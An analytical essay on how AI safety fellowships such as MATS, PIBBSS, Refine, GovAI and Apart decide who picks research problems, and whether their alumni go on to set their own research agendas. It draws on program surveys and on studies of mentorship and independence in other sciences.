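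In its 2024 retrospective, PIBBSS wrote that more senior fellows had produced more sophisticated and complete research. Its examples include a mathematics professor working on the theory of how models learn and a biomedical researcher who made a discovery about the internal features of language models. Six of the eight mentors who rated their project's outcome gave it at least 7 out of 10. PIBBSS had also moved the program to London for the full three months and hired a dedicated director, so the difference between years again has several possible explanations.

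More experienced fellows still needed help. The 2024 fellows did more work with current AI systems, and PIBBSS listed technical support for experiments as something it needed to improve. A neuroscientist may know which question to ask about a language model but still spend a week getting the model to run. PIBBSS planned to strengthen research support in 2025 and to offer more structured help after the fellowship.

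The organization later took the name Principles of Intelligence. Its *Connecting scientists* describes a summer fellowship of about 20 people who each work with an AI safety mentor. A separate affiliate program gives established researchers 6 to 12 months of support tailored to their work. GovAI makes a similar distinction. Its three-month fellows choose a topic and get a supervisor, while its Research Scholars spend a year there and, according to GovAI, have "freedom to pursue many different projects", including policy research and starting new organizations. Both organizations therefore offer their longest periods of independent work outside the fellowships that newcomers usually enter.

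### Refine's attempt to create new agendas

Refine had a more ambitious goal than any of these fellowships. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) justified the program by arguing that the field needed many more approaches to conceptual alignment, which is theoretical work on how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Newcomers found the subject hard to enter, and the available mentorship concentrated on a few existing directions. The organizer wanted to help people develop radically different research agendas.

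Refine planned to take four or five fellows, cover their housing and travel, and pay them about $3,000 a month. They would spend the first month discussing what the alignment problem is, which approaches people had tried, and what each approach assumed. Over the next two months they would come up with new ideas, test them, and revise or discard them. By the end, each fellow was supposed to have one idea that was worth six more months of work and had a chance of winning a grant. Fellows did not have to work on Conjecture's agenda or the organizer's own ideas.

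Of the three-month programs covered here, Refine gave fellows the most practice at choosing research problems. Its fellows were supposed to spend two months generating and rejecting ideas, with someone there to criticize those ideas, whereas GovAI fellows settle on one proposal in week two and then carry it out.

Five people took part in Refine. Afterwards, two were pursuing their own research ideas, though neither was radically different from established approaches. One was still working out an idea, one had found a neglected opportunity to help build the field, and one wanted to learn more before doing alignment research. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, the organizer scored this as zero out of five against the original target and said there were no plans for another cohort.

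That score mainly shows how hard the target was to meet. Very few researchers ever start a radically different agenda, so a program with five participants could do everything right and still not produce one in three months. Refine did rather well if judged by whether fellows ended up with problems they had chosen themselves, since two had one and a third was on the way to one. The participants also wrote about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, and all said they would highly recommend the program. Some of them had worked on alignment before, which makes Refine's contribution harder to judge.

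The organizer blamed several mistakes. Refine had advertised mainly on websites and chat groups that already discussed AI safety, so its applicants resembled each other, and it was unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. The organizer thought independent conceptual researchers needed to be eager to start, cope with the emotional and financial strain, generate their own ideas, and admit mistakes. Most fellows did well on these, but every fellow needed to improve on at least one. The teaching also relied too much on the organizer's own concepts, when fellows needed a quick overview of existing work and early practice at finding flaws in theories.

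The organizer eventually doubted the goal as well. Training new researchers to find new directions leaves the hardest part, working out what would solve the problem, to somebody else. The organizer had ideas about that part and preferred to work on them directly. This is a good reason for one researcher to stop running a program, but a weaker one for an organization whose staff would not otherwise be doing alignment research.

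Refine never ran again, but some of its ideas returned in 2026, when AFFINE held a month-long seminar for thirty participants. They worked on how to frame the problem of aligning superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. The organizers argued that good mentors are scarce and that working under one discourages people from taking charge of the larger problem. Mentors gave talks and advice, but participants did most of the teaching, using an app to offer explanations of topics they knew.

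AFFINE told participants that it would not judge them on their output, but they didn't believe it and tried to guess what the organizers secretly wanted. The organizers had more success when they said plainly that they wanted ambitious theory, and nothing on which anyone could make much progress in a month. That probably reduced the guessing, but it also ruled out experiments, so a participant with an experimental question had less choice at AFFINE than in many mentor-led streams. Participants rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6 out of 10, but the organizers admitted that they couldn't measure whether people had thought more freely. For future seminars, they want to give individual participants a regular mentor for open-ended guidance, which would bring back some of the arrangement they had criticized.

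### Programs that moved towards mentors

Pivotal used to select its fellows first and match them with mentors later. In 2025, it asked people to apply to one or more named mentors instead. It promised well-scoped projects and guidance from researchers who had thought carefully about which contributions would be most valuable. Applicants could still ask Pivotal to find them a mentor, but it advised anyone who wanted this to consider ERA too.

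The change probably saves time. In a nine-week program, a fellow who spends two weeks looking for a question and a third week making it manageable has only six weeks left to answer it. The change also moves much of the decision about what to work on to the application stage, when applicants read the list of mentors, decide whose research they would like to join, and complete a work task for that mentor. Someone whose question interests none of those mentors has little reason to apply.

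Pivotal's later results are good, but they don't show whether the change caused them. In 2026, Pivotal reported that fellows rated the program's quality at 8.8 out of 10 and that about 90% of extension applications in its last cohort succeeded. It has not published comparable figures from before the change, and it warned that satisfaction scores are easy to game and don't measure research impact. Only about 3% of applicants get in, so fellows would probably be strong under either system. Pivotal's research managers still help fellows scope their projects, which suggests that choosing the mentor first hasn't fully solved that problem.

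GovAI's recent announcements could give the impression that it has made a similar change. In its *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* and its account of its fall program in Washington, GovAI wrote that fellows carried out a project "of their choice". In its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) and *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026), it replaced those words with "under expert guidance".

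For research fellows, only the wording seems to have changed. GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2026*, the call for applications to one of those cohorts, offered a topic of the fellow's choice. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* used both phrases, offering a project "of their choice under expert guidance". Both calls described the same two weeks of exploration and the same input from a supervisor, and the calls for 2027 keep the free choice of topic. GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* used neither phrase, so the phrases were never a reliable guide to the rules.

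GovAI did change the rules on its Applied Track, which is for people who want to do work other than research, such as communications or running events. The *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* let fellows choose their own projects and gave them two weeks to decide. In the next cohort, the *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, GovAI or a partner organization pitches the projects. Partners had already submitted some projects in Summer 2026, so the change may have started before GovAI wrote it into the rules. GovAI doesn't give a reason, but one possible reason is that a communications strategy needs an organization that intends to use it, while a paper can be useful even if nobody asked for it.

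Apart has added mentor-led work while keeping its original format. In its Partnered Fellowships, experts from other organizations define the projects and mentor the fellows, while Apart handles recruitment, management and computing. Apart Research's *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship* describes one example, in which small teams work on how to specify and check secure software. Partner organizations have a reason to support this format because it advances research they already want to do. A fellow with an original question, by contrast, has to produce something first and then find support.

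### Should newcomers choose?

Choosing a research problem is a skill that usually takes practice. A fellow who works on assigned problems for a year may become very good at experiments and still not know how to compare two research questions. Fellows who start with their own question have to practice this early, while they have a supervisor and nobody expects much from them.

The best reply is that practice is only useful with feedback, and feedback on the choice of a problem is slow. Fellows can find out within hours or days that an experiment failed, but it may take years to find out whether a question was worth asking. A fellow who picks one question in a 12-week program may never learn whether it was a good one. They might learn more by watching a mentor reject twenty ideas, which is roughly what Nanda means by lending fellows research taste.

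This objection is strong against programs where fellows choose a problem once, early on, and spend the rest of the program working on it. It is weaker against Refine, where fellows spend two months generating and discarding ideas, and Apart, where they spend five weeks trying variations. These fellows can choose several times and hear quickly from other people when an idea has an obvious flaw. They still have to wait to learn whether the surviving idea matters, as a mentor would.

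AFFINE's organizers also argued that AI models are getting very good at well-specified problems with a clear way to check the answer, such as coding and technical mathematics, but are less good at deciding how to frame a confused subject. If this continues, people who can find the right question will be scarcer than people who can answer one, and a fellowship that mainly teaches execution will be training people for work that AI can do. Fellows may still need to carry out experiments to learn which questions have answers. But a fellow with a capable model can test more ideas in a week than before, so newcomers lose less time when they choose badly.

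Advocates also expect fellow-chosen research to be more varied. The ERA list and the 2023 PIBBSS projects support this, since few AI safety mentors would have proposed studying army ants. But Refine's fellows were free to work on anything, and the two who had settled on a direction stayed fairly close to existing approaches. They came from communities that read and discussed much the same things. PIBBSS recruited from many sciences but had trouble attracting social scientists, and after 2024 it wanted a better balance of research directions. So the variety seems to depend heavily on who a program admits, and a mentor-led program could get some of it by recruiting mentors from other fields.

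Pivotal's concern about scope is the most practical argument against letting newcomers choose, because beginners tend to pick questions that are too large. Someone who wants to know whether AI will make cyberattacks worse can easily read for six weeks without finding anything to measure. Programs usually address this by assigning a mentor's project, but a supervisor can also narrow the fellow's own question. GovAI has fellows write their proposal with a supervisor's input, and ERA helps fellows develop their ideas after admission. Both approaches take weeks, either from a short program or from the supervisor's time before it starts. Whether that time is well spent depends on how important the final paper is to the program.

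A fellow's own question may also interest nobody else. MATS mentors reported that time for one more fellow would come out of their own projects, and they would presumably give it up more willingly for a fellow who was helping with those projects. Still, eight of nine PIBBSS mentors in 2024 said they were somewhat or pretty likely to want to mentor again, and most rated their mentoring as more useful than their typical work. Several PIBBSS mentors from 2023 said they valued ideas from outside their field, and one learned a new theorem from a fellow. But a mentor has more to learn from a neuroscience postdoc than from a second-year student, so this enthusiasm may not extend to younger fellows.

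Apart handles the shortage by using fewer mentors. Research project managers provide most of the support, and experts join occasionally. Apart estimates that its core team's support costs about $1,000 for each Studio participant and $5,000 for each Fellowship participant. Partners also provide free computing. This is cheap compared with a residential program that pays for stipends and housing. The disadvantage is that a project manager may not notice that someone has already answered the fellow's question.

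Poorly scoped projects with little supervision should produce weaker papers, and David Lindner, the Google DeepMind mentor who preferred to offer MATS fellows a list, expected this. Apart's results at least show that fellow-chosen projects can reach a reasonable standard. Apart reported that many recent Studio proposals had gone straight into workshops at NeurIPS. Workshops are easier to get into than the main conference, where Apart had one paper accepted between June and November 2025. Apart also drops most projects before they become papers, so its papers come from the ideas that survived. Nobody has published a comparison of fellows in the same program working on chosen and assigned problems, so the size of any loss in quality is unknown.

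A weaker first paper could still be worthwhile for a fellow who learns to choose better problems, but less so for one who needs that paper to get a job. A fellow with savings or a professorship to return to can more safely spend a summer on a risky question, which may be one reason programs that let fellows choose their own problems attract experienced people.

### Is this a format for experienced researchers?

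Most people in these programs have some experience. PIBBSS mainly takes people at PhD level or above. Apart's participants have a median of 4.3 years of professional experience, and only 26% are students. GovAI has no formal requirements, but it expects the most promising candidates to have done graduate study, research or relevant professional work.

"Experience" here can mean either research experience or industry experience. The law professor at PIBBSS was new to AI safety but not to research, and wrote a paper on how legal liability for harm could make AI developers more careful. A legal scholar already knows how to find a question, narrow it, and recognize when an argument isn't working. A software engineer with four years in industry might know far more about AI but never have chosen a research question. Apart's median includes both kinds of experience, so we can't tell from it how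 many of its fellows had done research before.

ERA provides the best evidence that younger people can take part. It says that formal research experience is helpful but not required, and at least three of its 30 fellows in Summer 2025 were undergraduates. One was already doing research in a lab at MIT, and another did contract work for METR, which tests what AI models can do. The third was about to begin a second year at Oxford. These students were unusually well prepared, and ERA has not reported how their projects compared with those of the postdocs and professionals in the same cohort.

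The claim that free choice works mainly for experienced researchers fits what PIBBSS observed, but experienced researchers would probably produce better work on assigned problems too. To support the claim, a program would have to show that beginners lose more than experienced researchers do by choosing their own problems. None of these programs has published that comparison. Experience in AI safety also isn't enough, since some of Refine's participants had already worked on alignment and none met the program's target.

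For now, PIBBSS's 2023 rule seems sensible. A fellow could work without a mentor if the organizers liked the idea and had evidence that the fellow could manage alone. A newcomer may have an excellent idea but usually lacks that evidence, and a hackathon is a quick way to get some. If Ruth spent a weekend testing whether a model can install a repair without crashing a server, and a few more weeks revising the question after talking to hospital staff, an organizer would have something to judge besides her CV. She would also find out whether she liked working without anyone to tell her what to do next.

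## Do fellows go on to set their own research agendas?

The most direct way to find out is to ask alumni, a few years after a program, which questions they work on and where those questions came from. Refine's organizer did roughly this by counting new agendas, but Refine had only five participants. MATS has hundreds of alumni and has surveyed them more than once, but it mostly asked about skills, jobs and publications, so its evidence about agendas is indirect.

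### Ratings of research taste

The MATS question closest to this subject was about research taste. In Winter 2023-24, fellows rated how well they could "independently iterate on research direction" at the start and end of the program. Examples of this skill included designing and updating research proposals, noticing confusion, and getting out of unproductive directions. Mentors had rated fellows on a similar scale the previous summer, but one description matched a different number.

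| Score | Fellows rating themselves, Winter 2023-24 | Mentors rating fellows, Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Could lead a research team | Could lead a research team |
| 8 | Usually finds and pursues good directions independently | No description |
| 7 | No description | Usually finds and pursues good directions independently |
| 5 | Knows when they are stuck, but may not find a better direction | Knows when they are stuck, but may not find a better direction |
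| 3 | Often unsure when to stop and switch to something else | No description |
| 1 | Needs significant guidance | Needs significant guidance |

MATS reported that the winter fellows' ratings of their own research taste rose by an average of 1.35 points, less than their ratings for technical skill (1.53) and for understanding other organizations' agendas (1.93). The significance of a 1.35-point gain depends on where a fellow started. Someone who moves from 3 to a little over 4 still has trouble knowing when to drop a research direction, while someone who moves from 7 to a little over 8 can usually find good directions alone.

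Ruth might have given herself a 5 at the start of her program and a 7 at the end. Most of that gain would be real, since she had come to doubt the whole problem on her own. But she only pursued directions within her mentor's question, and she never found out whether her idea about installing repairs was any good. The scale doesn't separate choosing directions within a project from choosing the project.

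Self-ratings can also understate or overstate improvement. Some fellows rated themselves lower at the end than at the start, and MATS suggested that they might have discovered how much they didn't know. A fellow whose standards rise this way could improve a lot and report no change. But people who have just spent ten weeks in a program also have some motive to believe that it helped.

In Summer 2023, MATS asked fellows only at the end how much the program had improved their ability to iterate on a research direction independently, on a scale from 1 (no change) to 10 (a significant increase). The average was 6.9. This can't be compared with the winter's 1.35, because the summer fellows rated the size of the improvement itself.

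The summer fellows' comments are more informative than the average. Rocket and colleagues quote one who used to assume that other people had already answered every question about a paper or found it uninteresting, but who came to believe that safety research still had plenty of easy and useful questions left. Another credited conversations with other fellows, who quickly pointed out which approaches would fail or have little impact. A third had become better at finding efficient ways to disprove a hypothesis. All three had probably become better researchers, but the first fellow's change matters most here, because people rarely propose questions if they think no good ones are left.

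Mentors rated fellows' taste at an average of 7.1 in Summer 2023 and 7.2 halfway through the winter program. On the summer scale, 7.1 means the average fellow could usually find and pursue good directions independently. If winter mentors used the same scale as winter fellows, 7.2 means the average fellow couldn't quite do so. The winter group is unlikely to have been worse, so mentors probably gave about a 7 to a fellow they thought was good, however the scale described that score.

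Later ratings fit this explanation. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* (2026), from the unsigned site that analyzes MATS's data, reports average ratings between 7.16 and 7.52 for each of the four cohorts from Summer 2024 to Winter 2026. Those ratings covered other qualities, but mentors' ratings of different qualities tend to rise and fall together. Rocket and colleagues also warned that mentors have different standards and that some did not respond.

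The later evaluations that the site analyzes have no separate rating for taste, but reviewers scored applicants on "research independence" for Summer 2025 and Winter 2026. According to *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026), this score seemed somewhat useful for predicting mentors' ratings. But all the application data in the analysis explained only 8 to 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. (The paper's text puts the figure below 25%, which is wrong for two of its three cohorts.) The paper attributes much of the rest to factors after admission, such as the project itself and the fit between fellow and mentor. A fellow with an average idea and a well-designed project from a mentor may therefore look better than one who is struggling with an original question.

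*MATS fellow selection* mentions a two-part research-taste test in its recommendations for choosing future fellows. If MATS gave fellows a similar test at the end of the program, it could measure their improvement without relying on their self-assessments, though the test would still cover only questions that someone else had set.

### What mentors thought fellows could achieve

In Winter 2023-24, MATS asked mentors which career outcomes each fellow could likely achieve within a year "if they wanted to". Of the 56 fellows evaluated, mentors thought 43 could publish a first-author paper at a top conference, 23 could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI lab, and nine could found a new AI safety research organization.

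Mentors were confident in most fellows as researchers but in far fewer as founders. More than nine may be capable of setting an agenda, because a founder also has to raise money and hire people, and a fellow with excellent questions might be bad at both. A mentor might also have confidence in an energetic fellow as a founder while expecting the new organization to pursue the mentor's own ideas.

The phrase "if they wanted to" makes the forecasts hard to check. Even if none of the nine had founded anything a year later, their mentors could still have been right about what the fellows were able to do. MATS could have asked something more useful, such as whether the mentor would trust the fellow to decide what a small team should work on for the next two years.

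### What alumni were doing in 2024

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from Winter 2021-22 to Summer 2023. Seventy-two of them (46%) responded. About half of the respondents were working or interning on making AI systems safe, and 29% (about 21 people) were doing alignment research independently.

The survey's best measure of ownership is the share of independent researchers, but some may have been independent because they hadn't found a job, as with the alumni of the Spring 2024 extension. One respondent had been applying for safety positions for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful. Another called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and was grateful for the connections made at MATS.

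Some of these people might have worked independently even without MATS. In Winter 2023-24, 24% of fellows said that if the program hadn't existed, they would most likely have spent the winter doing independent alignment research without a mentor. These fellows were in a later cohort than the people in the alumni survey, and their answers covered only one winter, but the figure is close enough to 29% to be a reason for caution.

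Respondents' descriptions of their plans are better evidence than the job categories. One respondent wanted to work out how to divide neural networks into meaningful parts. They thought interpretability couldn't properly begin until someone had done this, and that research on agents and then on alignment would depend on the results. This plan is a research agenda because it has several connected questions and a reason for their order. The respondent was also building a team and mentoring others.

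Another respondent had about ten project ideas and planned to start with quick ones, especially those that would affect other people's work. This respondent was clearly choosing problems, though ten projects only form an agenda if something connects them. A third was about to study model organisms at Anthropic on the team of Evan Hubinger, who had mentored at MATS for several programs, and explained why that research could inform future safety policies. This respondent seems to have had a good theory of change for someone else's agenda, and the field also needs people who can contribute in that way.

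Others were building on work they had started at MATS. A PhD student at Imperial College was trying to turn an idea from the program into a doctoral project, and a first-year graduate student at Oxford was continuing research that had grown out of it. MATS published only a selection of answers, so they don't show how common each kind of career is.

Alumni also described learning how to think about the field. One said the most valuable part of MATS was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". MATS would want this, since it encourages fellows to learn how their mentors see a problem. Learning this could make fellows better at choosing questions, or lead them to choose the ones their mentors would have chosen. MATS would need to compare alumni's current questions with their former mentors' agendas to tell which.

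### What alumni credited in 2025

MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. The published analysis uses 106 of them. It covers alumni's jobs, funding and publications, and how they thought MATS had helped them, but it doesn't measure whether they had set their own research agendas.

The analysis comes from the same unsigned site, whose writer probably works for or with MATS. The site's notes mention saving a data problem "to project memory", which sounds like something an AI coding agent would write, so a model may have done at least part of the analysis.

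The text of the analysis also contradicts its table. In the table, 32 alumni credit MATS with increased research or technical skill, the most common answer, followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24), a reference from their mentor (21) and one-to-one support from MATS staff (13). But according to the text, connections and résumés "dominate the list" and alumni named skill less often. *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* (2026), a summary on the same site, repeats this conclusion.

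A fairer conclusion than the takeaway is that alumni valued both what they learned and what MATS did for their reputation. Résumés, connections and references add up to 75 mentions, more than twice as many as skill, which gives the takeaway some support. But one person could presumably give several answers, and it isn't obvious why three categories should be added together and compared with one. Alumni also cited both kinds of benefit in the 2024 survey. When MATS asked how the program had helped them in job applications, 49% mentioned research or technical skills and 38% mentioned credentials that employers could recognize.

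Even if everyone agreed that skill came first, that would not be strong evidence that fellows set their own agendas, because someone who learned to recognize an important question and someone who learned to debug training code would both choose "research/technical skill". References and connections could matter as much for ownership, since a researcher with an unusual question needs someone to vouch for them and people to work with.

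### Is founding an organization a sign of a new agenda?

MATS wrote in its call for Autumn 2026 applications that 10% of alumni who graduated before 2025 had co-founded active AI safety startups. It gave the same figure in an earlier call and named Apollo Research, Atla AI, Timaeus, Leap Labs, Theorem Labs and Workshop Labs among the companies.

Several alumni told MATS in 2024 that they had started organizations to pursue a specific research agenda. One of them, who founded Timaeus, thought that something like its agenda would probably have appeared without MATS, but more than a year later. The founder of Cadenza Labs thought that the organization probably wouldn't exist in any form without MATS.

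According to MATS, Apollo Research's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, is an alumnus who believes that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", and he has since returned as a mentor. Returning as a mentor is arguably a better sign of having a research agenda than starting a company, because a mentor needs enough connected questions to keep several fellows busy. MATS could easily count the alumni who have returned as mentors and check how many offer projects that differ from those of their own former mentors.

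Founding an organization is otherwise a rather poor proxy for setting a research agenda. If Ruth and two other fellows started a company that sold her mentor's repair benchmark to software firms, MATS could count all three as co-founders, although none of them would have a new research question. If Ruth instead joined a university and spent five years studying why companies are slow to install repairs, she would have her own agenda, but MATS's figures would count her only as someone who works in the field.

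Many valuable organizations don't do research. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, argues that the field should give more status to people who start organizations. His list of successful ones includes BlueDot, which runs courses, and Constellation, which runs a shared office, alongside research groups such as Redwood. MATS's new founding track is for "entrepreneurial generalists" who want to launch safety initiatives, so the share of alumni who become founders could rise even if the share who set research agendas does not. MATS also counts only "active" organizations in its claim, which leaves out those that have closed, including any that closed because their original idea didn't work when they tested it.

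### More agenda-setters, but a smaller share?

MATS sorts researchers into types that include "Iterators", who advance an existing line of research through experiments, and "Connectors", who link theory to experiments and often open new lines of research. In the comments on the same post, Kidd wrote that MATS places its alumni mostly as Iterators. The share of fellows who are strong Connectors seemed to Kidd to have fallen over time, although their number had generally grown with the program.

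If Kidd is right, each new fellow is less likely than before to start an agenda, but MATS produces more new agendas each year. Kidd gave no counts, so we can't tell how large either change is. Kidd's explanation was that MATS had moved from theoretical towards empirical mentors and agendas.

A critic in the same discussion was much less happy about the change and claimed that half the fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival by the end of the program. Kidd thought this was false, but was willing to bet that the average fellow spent far more time on experiments, and less on reading about strategy, than three years earlier. Kidd considered this shift a good thing. MATS had often tried to run strategy workshops and reading groups, but few fellows had taken much interest.

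The disagreement matters because choosing an agenda requires some view of what could go wrong with AI. A fellow without such a view can do excellent work on a mentor's question but will struggle to decide which question to work on next. Both the critic's figure and Kidd's denial are based on personal impressions.

Kidd also argued that fellows had become stronger. MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% in Summer 2022 to 4.3% in Summer 2025, and Kidd wrote that measures of technical ability, including mentors' ratings, had consistently increased. The critic replied that a falling acceptance rate mainly reflects demand for places, and that ratings may have risen because more mentors were looking for machine learning skill. The average ratings published in *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* don't clearly support Kidd. They were 7.20 for Summer 2024, 7.34 for the following winter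 and 7.16 for Summer 2025. However, these ratings combine technical skill with other qualities, so technical skill could have improved without raising the average. None of this evidence would show whether fellows had become better at choosing problems.

### Does a strong paper show independence?

Programs can count papers far more easily than research agendas. One reader of MATS's Summer 2023 results pointed out that mentors may hand fellows ready-made projects, but still thought output was a fairly good way to judge a program. The reader saw good, original research during MATS as a strong sign of a fellow's potential, and thought MATS should consider changing something if a whole cohort produced nothing original.

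That seems right, but a publication list rarely shows who had the original idea. Ruth would be first author of the repair paper, and her mentor would probably be listed last, as supervisors usually are. A reader would not know that her mentor had chosen the research question before she applied.

MATS expected most of its impact to come from what fellows did later. It thought nobody could properly judge a fellow's research and career until three to twelve months after the program, and it promised a separate analysis of alumni. The 2024 survey provided a good deal of information about alumni's careers but much less about whether they were working on their own research questions or someone else's.

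The reader also suspected that the best one to five fellows in a cohort might account for most of its impact, which MATS found plausible. If so, averages are the wrong measure, because an average taste rating of 7.2 could come from a cohort with three future leaders of the field or from one with none. A list of alumni who had started an agenda, with a paragraph on where each agenda came from, would be much more informative.

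Publication counts are also a problem because they depend heavily on how long people have had to publish. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* found at least one publication for 94% of the 33 alumni whose last stage was the extension after Summer 2024, but for only 14% of the Winter 2026 fellows. It attributes most of the apparent decline across cohorts to newer fellows having had less time to publish. Grades for research plans can't replace publication counts, since MATS found the grades almost unrelated to later publications.

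### Missing comparisons

About 85 of the alumni MATS tried to survey in 2024 did not respond. If none of them was an independent researcher, the true share of independent researchers was about 13% instead of 29%. People who have left the field have less reason to fill in a survey about it, so the true share is probably below 29%. The 2025 survey has the same weakness.

Even a complete survey of alumni would need a comparison group. In an undated comment, Kidd observed that many rejected applicants are very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety. Kidd thought the right comparison for a fellow was a junior researcher who gets funding, moves to a city with many safety researchers, and hopes to find a mentor there. That researcher might have more freedom than a MATS fellow but might also waste a year.

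MATS could use its own waiting list to find a comparison group. About 63 applicants were placed on the list for Summer 2026, and those who never got a place should be fairly similar to the last people admitted. In 2028, MATS could ask both groups what they are working on and who first proposed it. The answers would help show whether attending MATS makes people more likely to set their own research agendas.

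To learn whether choosing a project makes a difference, MATS would also have to compare fellows who chose their own projects with fellows who didn't. It already has some of the data. The Summer 2023 fellows reported how much control they had over their research direction, and the 2024 alumni survey covered the same cohort, but MATS's report on the survey doesn't connect the two. The comparison would be small, since only about 15 fellows had total creative control and perhaps seven of them answered the later survey. It would also be biased, because some mentors gave the most freedom to people who had already led projects.

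Some MATS mentors would be equally happy to assign a project or let the fellow propose one. In their streams, MATS could decide by lottery which fellows propose their own projects, then ask all the fellows two years later where their current research question came from. MATS now plans cohorts of about 120 fellows and says it plans three cohorts a year, so it could soon collect enough answers for a useful comparison.

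## What do studies of other sciences show about trainees who choose their own problems?

No fellowship has run a lottery like this, so the nearest evidence comes from doctoral students and undergraduates in other sciences. People may want trainees to choose their own problems because they think choosing makes trainees care more about the work, that it teaches them to choose well, or that researchers who leave their mentors' topics make more important discoveries. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a fellow can be excited about a hopeless question, and a mentor can assign a question far from the mentor's own published work.

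### Do people who leave their mentors' topics do better?

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, followed 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, mainly to learn whether good mentors produce successful scientists. This is hard to establish because talented students seek out talented mentors. They therefore grouped mentors who had looked alike on 11 measures, including field, citations and number of students, until one of them won a first scientific prize. Students couldn't have known who would win, so the mentors in a group should have attracted students of similar ability. The future prizewinners' students had about twice the odds of winning a prize as the other mentors' students.

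Ma and colleagues also measured how much each protégé's topics differed from the mentor's. An increase of 0.1 on their scale went with about 20% higher odds of winning a prize and 35% higher odds of election to the US National Academy of Sciences. The article doesn't say how far apart typical pairs were, so it is hard to tell whether 0.1 is a large step. Protégés who wrote a larger share of their papers with their mentors were less likely to succeed. (The size of this effect is uncertain, because the figure in the article's text is about half the one in its table.)

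The matching makes the mentors comparable, but it doesn't help much with the finding about topics. Two students of the same mentor can still differ greatly in ability, and the more able one may be the one who leaves the mentor's topic. The topic measure also compares the work of whole careers, so a scientist who succeeded on the mentor's topic and then used the resulting grants to explore new ones would look independent too.

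*The independence paradox in scientific careers* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a later study that Ma also worked on, found that trainees had the most success when their research was moderately distant from their mentor's. The study covered about 500,000 pairs of mentors and trainees in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. For each pair, the researchers built a network of both people's papers, linking two papers whenever another paper cited both. They measured distance as the average number of links on the shortest path between the mentor's papers and the trainee's. Trainees' citations rose with distance up to a point and then fell. A second measure of distance, based on the meaning of the papers' text, gave the same pattern.

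Trainees who eventually outdid their mentors tended to start in the mentor's secondary topics, where the mentor published relatively little, and develop their own topics later. In chemistry, about 39% of all trainees had more impact than their mentors on secondary topics, but only 3% did on primary ones. Part of this gap exists because it is easier to overtake someone on a subject they rarely write about. Still, the pattern suggests an option Ruth and her mentor never discussed. If her mentor had once written a short paper on why companies delay software updates, Ruth could have started with that topic, because it was close to her own question and her mentor would have known something about it.

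Xing and colleagues limited their main statistical analysis to people with careers of at least 30 years. They acknowledge that this leaves out trainees who tried to become independent early, failed and left academia. If such people were common, early independence was riskier than it looks from the survivors' careers.

A French study partly avoids this problem because it includes people who left. Patsali, Pezzoni and Visentin (2024), in *Research independence*, compared the thesis abstracts of 42,630 science and engineering PhD students with the papers their supervisors published around the same time. A program scored how similar each abstract was to each of the supervisor's papers, and a student's independence was 1 minus the highest score. For example, one supervisor had written about inflatable tubes. A student who modeled the buckling of pressurized tubes got a low independence score,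 and another who modeled the growth of sea life on oil platforms got a high one.

About half the students were still publishing from an academic institution in the five years after the PhD period. A student one standard deviation more independent than another was one percentage point more likely to be among them. Most of this difference came from the least independent quarter of students, who were at least three points less likely to stay than the rest. Among the other students, the more independent ones were not clearly more likely to stay. So there is no sign that independent students dropped out in large numbers, though five years is short compared with the careers that Xing and colleagues studied.

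The independent students who stayed published slightly more papers (0.13 more per standard deviation, or 2%), but each paper received about 8% fewer citations. They were also a little less likely to get a position abroad. Patsali and colleagues suggest that students who leave their supervisor's subject benefit less from the supervisor's reputation and contacts. Independence was associated with better results in mathematics and physics, but with worse ones in engineering and in medicine, biology and chemistry. AI safety draws on both mathematics and engineering, so it isn't clear which result to expect in a fellowship.

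Independence goes with prizes in one study and fewer citations in another, perhaps because a new subject may need more than five years to attract readers. Another possible explanation is that prizes go to very few people. If leaving a mentor's topic produces more failures and also more great successes, average citations could fall while the chance of a prize rises. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, found something similar among more than 95,000 scientists. People whose PhD supervisors came from different specialties were more likely to train many students, and also more likely to train none. That result concerns the variety among supervisors, not the student's choice of topic, but it is a reason to be careful with averages.

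### Are independent trainees just abler?

The main rival explanation for all these findings is that more capable trainees both choose their own topics and succeed. Ruth came to doubt her benchmark because she sought out people who defend company networks. Someone with that much initiative would probably do well on any problem. If she moved to her own question and won a prize ten years later, her case would strengthen the correlation between independence and success even if the move had made no difference.

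Research on computer scientists, the closest of these groups to most AI safety researchers, shows how early such differences appear. Rosenfeld and Maksimov (2022), in *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?*, sorted 3,401 people by how often they wrote papers with their advisor after the PhD. They compared the groups' citations and h-indexes. (A researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.)

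| Joint papers after the PhD | Researchers | Share of papers written with advisor during the PhD | Average h-index after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped almost at once | 1,950 | 49% | 24 |
| Declined over about five years | 1,155 | 61% | 22 |
| Continued | 296 | 69% | 20 |

The people who stopped at once did best, but they had already been the most independent during the PhD, so the break with the advisor may have resulted from their abilities or habits rather than caused their success. Neither early productivity nor the advisor's success explains the gap, because the most and least independent groups had published about the same number of papers as students, and the least independent group had slightly more successful advisors. But a count of papers is a crude measure of ability, and joint papers are an imperfect measure of problem choice, since people can write alone for years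 about a question their advisor gave them.

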